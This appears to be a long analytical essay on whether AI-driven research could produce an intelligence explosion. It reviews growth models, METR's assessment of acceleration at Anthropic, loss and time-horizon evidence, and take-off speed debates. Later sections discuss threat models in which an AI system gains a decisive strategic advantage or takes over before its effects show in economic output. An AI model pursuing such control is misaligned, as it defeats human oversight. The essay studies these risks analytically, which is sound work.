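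That might work, but it assumes that the loop has already produced systems much better than people at AI research. It therefore helps more with spreading superhuman ability to other jobs than with first reaching it. Researchers also disagree about how much past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one researcher who attributes most algorithmic progress to data and a group that argues nearly the opposite. If the lone researcher is right, future gains might depend on whether AI systems can keep producing good training material. Filtering out bad web pages is probably a one-time gain, because each page can be removed only once, but AI agents may be able to design new training exercises indefinitely.

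### Tasks that resist automation

Thorstad argues that automating nine-tenths of the work would make it at most ten times faster, because the remaining tenth would be a bottleneck. This assumes that doing more of one part of the work can't make up for a shortage in another. But a team with little time to choose good experiments might compensate by running more of them.

Tadepalli gives a formula for the limit on research output when AI can do only some of the tasks. If AI can do a share α of them, even unlimited AI labour can't raise output above (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the human staff could produce alone, where σ measures how well work on one task can replace work on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61 as a central value for σ, taken from a model of automation in the wider economy.

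| Share of tasks AI can do | Highest output with σ = 0 | Highest output with σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

A few hard-to-automate tasks could therefore matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on how well other work can replace them. Output would approach these limits only if AI labour were extremely plentiful.

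According to Tadepalli, an explosion needs two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much of that work it does per unit of compute. If only efficiency improved, AI systems would do their part of the research very quickly, but progress would still depend on how fast people did the rest. If only capability improved, developers would have to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own returns to research effort, and both returns must be above 1.

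This corrects a weakness in the basic equation, which assumes that researchers differ only in how much work they do. If that were true, enough first-year computer science students could outperform the best AI researcher in the world. Ho and Whitfill similarly observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from how long a task AI systems can complete. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software. In METR's collection of test tasks, each doubling would let AI do about 60% of the work that was still too long for it.

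With the central figures, the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing the uncertain inputs for each at random from plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. In another 37%, only slow progress in efficiency prevented an explosion. How fast efficiency improves was by far the most important unknown. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved slowest, compared with 85% of the fifth where it improved fastest.

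Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure describes the spread of published estimates, not the probability of an explosion. The calculation leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training, and including them could only make an explosion less likely. The capability estimate may also be too high, because it assumes that an AI system can do any task up to a certain length, however vague the goal.

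Even when AI speeds up research, the acceleration may be temporary. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of compute, 80 in a step that AI can improve and 20 in a step that it can't. If AI halves the first step in every round, the total falls from 100 to 60, then to 40, 30 and 25. The first round makes training 1.67 times as efficient and the fourth only 1.2 times. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Efficiency can never rise more than fivefold unless AI learns to improve the second step, but someone who saw only the first round might reasonably expect an explosion.

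### Training time

Training runs of three months or more are too slow for the first worked case, in which the third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth takes 16 days. If every doubling needed a new three-month run, the nine would take about 29 months instead of 17. But one run could produce several doublings, and developers can also improve a finished model by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools, which takes less time than training a new one.

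Eth and Davidson argue that efficiency gains would shorten the runs. If a new method needs half the compute to reach the same ability, a developer can reach it in half the time on the same chips. But a developer who wants the most capable model may prefer to keep the run at three months and use the saved compute to train a better model.

Researchers have to finish an improvement and put it to use before it can help make the next one, whereas in the growth equation every tiny improvement helps immediately. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines how much this delay matters. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the *generation time*.

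Suppose a system with ability *A* adds *A*² to its ability every three months. If it starts at 1, its successors have abilities of 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but ability stays finite after any number of generations. If improvements instead took effect continuously at the same initial rate, ability would become infinite at the end of the first three months, when the delayed system would only have doubled.

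Ord proves that ability can become infinite in a finite time only if it grows without limit and the generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. The times in Chalmers's speed explosion meet the second condition, because each is half the one before. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink too slowly, so their sum grows without limit. With those times, ability can't become infinite in a finite time, even if every generation improves by far more than the last.

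Because training and testing a new system takes time, Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. He therefore expects a period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers can't shorten the loop further. This counts against predictions of a literal mathematical singularity. It is much less reassuring about an explosion in the ordinary sense, because a millionfold increase in 15 months would be enough to overwhelm any institution that tried to keep up.

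Ord also notes that many of these calculations describe a growing supply of AI labour rather than growing intelligence. He regards them as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter. Calculating that effect would require a measure of intelligence, and he points out that researchers don't agree on one.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI systems have reached *self-sustaining acceleration*, where AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in compute or human labour. An explosion driven by software alone would require this.

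They multiply three numbers and check whether the product exceeds 1. The first is the return to research effort, which they estimate at 1 because research effort and software efficiency have both been growing about threefold a year. The second is how much research effort rises when AI systems improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. The third is how strongly that index responds to better software, which they put at 6.5. The product exceeds 1 only if the second number is above 1/6.5, meaning each point raises research effort by more than about 15%.

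Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison between two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Anthropic staff had reported that AI made them about four times as productive, while estimates from early 2025 showed no clear gain. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% would have required more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude the loop probably wasn't self-sustaining over that period.

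However, the result is sensitive to the estimates used. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. Using that figure would raise the return to research effort to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and they expect the newest models to add more per point than the older ones did.

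Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing. He also thinks that impressive test results hide sharply diminishing returns, and that real research is much harder than the tests.

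Naam's article links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but under their figures the loop is too weak by a factor of less than two. For their calculation to make it 5 to 10 times too weak, AI would need to have made researchers only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, instead of four times. That is possible, because people often overestimate how much a tool helps them. So the disagreement depends largely on how much AI is actually speeding up research inside the companies.

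Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. Figures that OpenAI published two months later show perplexity falling much faster since early 2026. This weakens his argument, although the figures don't show how much of the change came from AI doing research rather than from people or extra compute. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be wrong too.

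The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's article on his blog, is undecided. He thinks Naam's case rests on many assumptions, but he doubts that the answer matters much in practice, because AI will probably soon be far better than people at most things either way. I think the answer matters a good deal for control. A government can write new safety rules, see how they fail and revise them if it has six years to respond, but it may not finish drafting them in 17 months.

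Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is initially more likely in work that a computer can check than in AI abilities generally. The loop might therefore produce systems that are extraordinarily good at training more efficient models but only slightly better at tasks such as diagnosing patients.

All these calculations assume a fixed supply of chips. This simplifies them but leaves out another loop, in which companies earn more money from better AI and spend it on chips and data to build still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could sustain acceleration even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone. It would be slower, because it requires building data centres and supplying them with power. It could also meet local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

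## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

People who use AI at work are poor judges of how much time it saves them. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source software they knew well. It randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the trial doesn't show how much AI helps programmers now, but it is a good reason to distrust any figure that comes from asking staff.

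METR (2026) later collected new data on how AI affects programmers' speed. This time AI did seem to save time, but many programmers no longer wanted to work without it and held back tasks they might have had to do by hand. If AI helps most with those tasks, the measured time savings were smaller than the real ones.

Surveys inside the companies have the same weakness as the programmers' guesses. In one survey, the heaviest users of AI at Anthropic reported a median twofold gain, but wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, cited the trial as a reason to doubt it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another staff survey, which Anthropic had used as evidence that its models couldn't yet automate research. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

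### The assessment at Anthropic

A company's models provide better evidence than its employees' opinions, because if AI is speeding up research, the models should be improving faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR checked this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models.

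The main result rests on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI created because no single test stays useful for long. Early models score near zero on a hard test, and later ones score near 100% on an easy one. The index gives each model an ability θ (theta) and each test a difficulty *b* and a steepness *a*, and it assumes that the model's expected score is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

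A computer then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit better scores 73%, and a model two units better scores 88%.

This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 50% on an old test, while model B scores 88% on the old test and 50% on a new one. Model C takes only the new test and scores 88%. If both tests have a steepness of 1, B is two units better than A, and C is two units better than B, so C is four units better than A. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies the same method to individual mathematics questions, then rescales the results to match the ECI by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

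As with chess ratings, equal steps on this scale multiply the odds of success by the same factor. If a model's odds of answering a given question used to double every six months, they double every three months once the index rises twice as fast. The index would also rise faster if developers trained their models more heavily on the kinds of tasks in the tests.

METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

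When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do. If the earlier figures were too low, the rise since then would look steeper than it was.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, that share means AI is adding about 70% to the old pace. The estimate for all developers, with the same 80% share, implies that AI is adding only about 30%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

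Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and say that Anthropic had removed supporting evidence. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the question.

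Anthropic's public risk report in August had been more cautious, acknowledging a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version, Anthropic thought the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded that factor. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

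*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the result also surprised METR. That is mildly reassuring, since METR evidently didn't set out to confirm what it already believed.

### Whether AI caused it

Progress sped up by about as much once before, when AI agents were too weak to have been the cause. In April 2026 Epoch AI examined four measures of AI ability and found acceleration in three: an index of mathematics tests, the length of software tasks that models can complete, and the ECI. The best explanation was a switch in 2024 to reasoning models, which started at a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast.

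*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, uses this to challenge METR's attribution. The 2024 acceleration happened mainly at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no sign of it until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the one from reasoning, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have learned to use reinforcement learning at scale later than OpenAI did.

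This is a serious objection, and METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it also saw internal data on reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist did not. A better training method would explain a single change of pace, but not a pace that kept increasing, unless developers kept finding methods as good as that one.

METR's graph is ambiguous. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the data and found that they also fit a sudden jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had ruled out a jump with no change of pace afterwards. Mowshowitz thinks that the public models alone could have fit even that pattern, and that the unreleased models rule it out. If so, the evidence for a lasting change of pace depends on a few models that outsiders can't test.

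### Agents, code and discoveries

Anthropic has also reported that the share of its research work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This share measures how closely people supervise the work, not how valuable the work is. It could have risen partly because busy researchers had learned to trust the agents more.

It is also hard to extrapolate. A straight line through those two figures would reach 51% after another five months, while an S-shaped curve, which often describes how a technology spreads, would reach about 92%. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027.

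In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI cautioned that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep up with measures such as the amount of code its researchers write.

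Two months later it published a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which shows how unevenly the agents perform. In October they completed, without help, an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25% when writing code to run finished models. Some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

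How much time an agent with a 46% success rate saves depends on how long it takes to check its work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the agent's work takes half an hour, and the researcher has to start again whenever the agent fails. The average time is then 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, so the work goes about 1.4 times as fast. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average rises to about 3.1 hours, slightly longer than doing the task by hand. Monitoring a training run suits an agent partly because a person can confirm an alarm quickly.

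Writing more code can also bring surprisingly little progress. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has built a model of this, though some colleagues disagree with it. The discussion of the model includes a simple case in which a researcher spends half her time writing code and the other half choosing what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding instantaneous and nothing else changes, she can at most double the number of projects she finishes and the amount of code she writes, because the rest of each project takes as long as before.

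If a company's staff write eight times as much code, they must be doing more than speeding up their old projects. They may be testing ideas that they would once have rejected after a few minutes' thought. Testing them can still be useful, but they are probably worse on average than the ideas the staff would have tested anyway.

Grendel1209 (2026), another LessWrong user, finds signs of this in OpenAI's figures in *Grendel1209's Shortform*. Researchers' use of AI has grown about tenfold since July, and the amount of code per contributor, read naively, suggests an eightfold gain, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion about Anthropic, because OpenAI's models are nearly as good and should be speeding up its research by a similar amount.

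The experiment count suggests that the extra code hasn't produced a matching increase in experiments, but it doesn't measure how much the company learned from those it ran. If chips limit how many experiments a company can run, AI could still speed up progress by choosing better ones or by finding faulty ones before they start. A company might also combine several small experiments into one large one.

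### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems because it measures the model before reinforcement learning begins. It is the average of −log *p* over the correct tokens, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives some values from OpenAI's test on its own code. The other two columns are calculated from these values.

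| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| The range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | about 50% |

(The typical probability is a geometric average, so a few very bad guesses pull it down a long way.)

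These small differences matter because a model makes a guess like this for every token, and one wrong guess can break a program. Cotra and Denain found a rate of 0.156 a year for the period since early 2026. At that rate, going from 0.76 to the range in the last row would take five or six months, compared with about three or four years at the old rate of 0.022 a year.

Part of the contrast comes from how little OpenAI's loss had improved before. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had lowered log-perplexity by 0.08. That drop would take more than three years at the fitted rate of 0.022 a year, but OpenAI released the two models within about a year of each other. So the slow period was mostly an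 early fall followed by a long plateau, with GPT-4.5 as the main exception.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw thinks the plateau explains the later fall. OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up pretraining. In March 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model as the result of two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI could then put unused computing power into several larger training runs in succession. In this account, people did the research at an ordinary pace, but its effects appear in the graph all at once because no successful training run had used it until then.

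The numbers fit this fairly well. If OpenAI's total improvement since GPT-4 had been spread evenly over the years, log-perplexity would have fallen by roughly 0.04 to 0.05 a year, with no change of pace in 2026. But the numbers would fit just as well if AI had done much of the recent research, because a graph of results can't show who found the improvements.

Greater scale could also have caused part of the fall. GPT-4.5 was unusually large, and its loss was about as low as that of GPT-5.5, a much later model. Raschka would like to see the graph redrawn with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would show whether newer models learn more from the same computation or just use more of it. Scale is a weaker explanation of progress at Anthropic. Kaplan says that better algorithms account for most of the growth in ability there in recent years, and that most Claude models released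 in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

Another problem with the measurements is that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected the figures for this. If a model's total loss on a passage is 90, its average loss per token is 0.9 when the passage is divided into 100 tokens and 1.0 when it is divided into 90, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. An uncorrected change could have hidden some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and made the later acceleration look larger. It couldn't have caused the fall in 2026, which came long after the change. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but points out that OpenAI's test text was small.

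Anthropic's loss is a useful comparison because it kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. After Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December, METR updated its analysis. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies used different test texts, so their curves aren't directly comparable. If the faster fall at Anthropic is real, a backlog of research at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation. Techkoll also gives a wider range for OpenAI's acceleration, about fourfold to tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend.

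### Why loss and test scores disagree

Test scores have not accelerated, though one might expect them to if the basic models are suddenly improving several times faster. Neither the ECI nor a similar index that METR maintains changed its trend when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly.

According to Techkoll, three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a short note on 5 December. Models also differ in how well they use a large number of output tokens, and the indices don't limit how many they write. Someone solving a hard problem on paper needs to understand each step, but also to try different approaches, notice mistakes and keep track of what has failed. Loss measures something closer to the quality of each step, so a model can get much better at long chains of reasoning while its loss stays the same.

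METR hypothesizes that the main source of progress in OpenAI's models has changed over time. It suggests that between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, progress came mainly from reasoning, so test scores rose while loss hardly moved. Since then, a larger share may have come from better base models. Overall ability could have grown steadily despite this change. METR published the hypothesis in its notes, which receive less review than its reports.

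Other evidence also suggests that AI can improve without much change in loss. Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised ability, as measured by the ECI and in other ways, but barely changed loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how quickly publicly downloadable reasoning models improve when the loss of their basic model stays the same. Their ECI scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure that this also holds for the leading companies' private models. But if roughly half of progress happens outside pretraining, a sevenfold acceleration in reducing loss would mean much less than a sevenfold acceleration in AI progress overall.

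### Longer tasks

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Researchers record how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, most of them in software. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes about half the time. The first estimates showed horizons doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. A later update, described in *METR Time Horizons*, put the doubling time for newer models at about 3.5 months, or more than tenfold growth a year.

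METR extended the test with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete still doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

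That doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people who set the times were unusually fast or slow, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, though, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

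Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore move a model's time horizon through most of that range at once. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Part of the early growth in time horizons may reflect the similar difficulty of these tasks more than improvement in the models.

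Measurement gets harder near the top of any test because few tasks remain that the best models fail. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had overstated the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had affected older models less. A long horizon also doesn't mean that a model is reliable. In January, METR (2026) estimated that it would take about 300 very different tasks in each length range to measure how long a task models can complete 99% of the time. METR's tasks were also all self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months involve working with others.

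The best models complete about half of the METR tasks that take a person a working week, but OpenAI's agents completed slightly less than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its own researchers gave them. Much of this gap probably exists because a researcher's request may depend on code that only a few colleagues understand or on a goal that nobody has fully written down.

Models are weaker still when success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't find any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But their judgement is also improving. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Choosing a research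 direction takes similar judgement, and it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

Epoch AI's fourth measure also suggests that progress has been uneven. It uses unusual machine-learning tasks on which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The measure showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

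### From faster progress to an explosion

An intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up research by more each time it improves. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates this loop into three links. Better models have to provide more research labour, that labour has to increase total research effort even if compute doesn't grow faster, and the effort has to produce better models. The parameter *r* measures the strength of the last link.

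Davidson is most impressed by how much useful labour recent models have added. METR's result also counts against the view that compute is a strict bottleneck, because progress had sped up while growth in compute had not. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, and some new algorithms might work only in larger training runs than companies can yet afford. Davidson has changed his mind only slightly on the third link. He now expects AI to automate research sooner than he did, but still thinks an explosion might or might not happen.

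Much of this depends on AI having caused the speed-up. If nostalgebraist is right that reinforcement learning caused it, the added labour did less than Davidson assumes, and the case against a compute bottleneck is weaker. Davidson points out that this would instead be evidence about the third link, because the same research effort would have produced more progress than expected. A new training method can produce such a gain once without making the next method easier to find.

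Even if AI caused most of the acceleration, a single doubling of pace isn't enough to tell an explosion from a spurt that soon ends. Anthropic's version of the index has been rising by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay's reading of METR's graph. It should rise by about 29 points again next year if the loop only sustains the new pace, or by about 55 if progress speeds up by another factor of 1.9. Davidson expects that full automation would make AI progress two to three times faster even without further acceleration, and he doubts that people could handle that.

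## How fast the change could come

Researchers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a take-off. They may call it fast because it takes little time, because ability jumps instead of rising gradually, or because one project gets far ahead of all the others. A take-off can be fast in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a laboratory might find a method that raised its system from the level of an average person to that of a good professor in one afternoon, then make no further progress for twenty years. The take-off would be slow in terms of time, even though it included a jump in ability.

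### How long and how smooth

Bostrom sorted take-offs by duration. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on his book, a slow take-off takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. A parliament could pass several laws during a slow take-off but might not have time to meet during a fast one. A loop that makes AI software 512 times as efficient in 17 months would still count as moderate on this scale.

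Bostrom also proposed a formula for the speed:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter by applying effort. At first the effort comes from people. Once the system does most of the work, effort grows with its intelligence, and the result depends on what happens to recalcitrance. Suppose effort equals intelligence, both start at 1, and intelligence at first grows by 1 unit a year:

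| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Time to reach 100 times the start |
|---|---|
| falls in proportion | just under a year |
| stays the same | 4.6 years |
| rises in proportion | 99 years |
| rises with the square of intelligence | about 5,000 years |

In the first row, the last doubling takes less than four days. But nobody has a unit for effort or recalcitrance, so the formula is more useful for organising arguments than for predicting dates.

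Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance, the difficulty of making an AI more intelligent, might be low. One is a hardware overhang, where so many chips already exist that the right program could immediately run at enormous scale. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* objected that this overhang seems to have been used up already and could happen only once. The claim that it has been used up looks weaker now, because a company whose AI became able to do research could run millions of copies on chips it already owns. Bostrom also suggested that one missing insight might hold AI back until a system leapt from below human level to far above it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls this grossly implausible, since AI had improved slowly and steadily for sixty years. Progress is no longer slow, but it has still come from larger models and many separate improvements.

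Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, suggested judging the speed of AI take-off by economic growth instead of by measuring intelligence. According to AI Impacts, a research group, he counts take-off as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now.

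Historical growth mostly fits a slow take-off in this sense. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and none since 3000 BC.

However, the test can miss what matters for control, because a system trained inside a data centre might become able to seize power before its owner had sold enough of its work to affect world output. AI has had no large effect on output so far, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

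A smooth take-off can also be very fast. If a system's ability doubled every month, it would rise by about 2.3% a day, but it would be 4,096 times as high after a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is close in height to the points a millimetre away. The post is about a report that Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, to all of it. He expected significantly superhuman systems within another year.

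### Whether one project could outrun the world

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI system could improve itself so quickly that the rest of the world couldn't keep up. They called this "foom", and their posts later became a book.

Yudkowsky's best argument for a fast change is that a project doesn't have to wait for anyone else if each improvement helps it make the next. The difference between human and chimpanzee brains is small compared with the difference in what the two species have achieved, and chimpanzees got no share of what humans gained. A project slightly ahead of its rivals might leave them behind in the same way.

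Hanson's best reason is that intelligence consists of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge rather than a single trick. One project can't produce all of these faster than the rest of the world combined, so it does better by trading and copying. Its own discoveries also spread to others. Britain, for example, industrialised first and grew rich, but other countries copied its machines and some eventually overtook it.

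Hanson expected the first advanced systems to be copies of human brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that this looks less likely now that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain copying, and that Christiano took over arguing for gradual change in 2018. But Hanson's argument about leaks doesn't depend on how the systems are built.

The returns to research effort, *r*, determine whether a small lead grows. Suppose two projects follow the same path, one two months behind the other. If software quality always doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's software is always about 1.36 times as good. If progress accelerates with an *r* of 1.39, as in the 17-month loop, that ratio reaches about 7.5 by the leader's ninth doubling. If *r* is 0.8, progress slows and the ratio shrinks to about 1.1. Yudkowsky's outcome therefore requires both accelerating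 progress and a follower that can't copy the leader.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months, when the group had expected three to nine. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano warned that China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and that American companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

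Other facts make a hidden lead more plausible. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones and run their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders can. Two companies with equally good products might therefore have internal models that differ much more. The evidence so far fits Hanson's view better, but it comes from a time when people still lead the research, and Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens once they no longer do.

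The leader in such a race could gain what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder could take control of the world and nobody could stop it. The holder could be a company, a government or an AI system. A short take-off makes such an advantage more likely. If the take-off lasts six weeks, a rival two months behind hasn't started when the leader finishes. If it lasts three years, the same rival has completed 34 of the 36 months by then.

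Even a large lead may not be decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't take over the world. A takeover also doesn't require one system to defeat all the others. In a lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and are in control, so that a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the American military. Many systems acting together could meet that definition.

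### AI 2027 against what happened

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells a detailed story in which a fictional company automates AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were later. For example, a forecaster could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still put the chance of superintelligence by 2030 at only 50%. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

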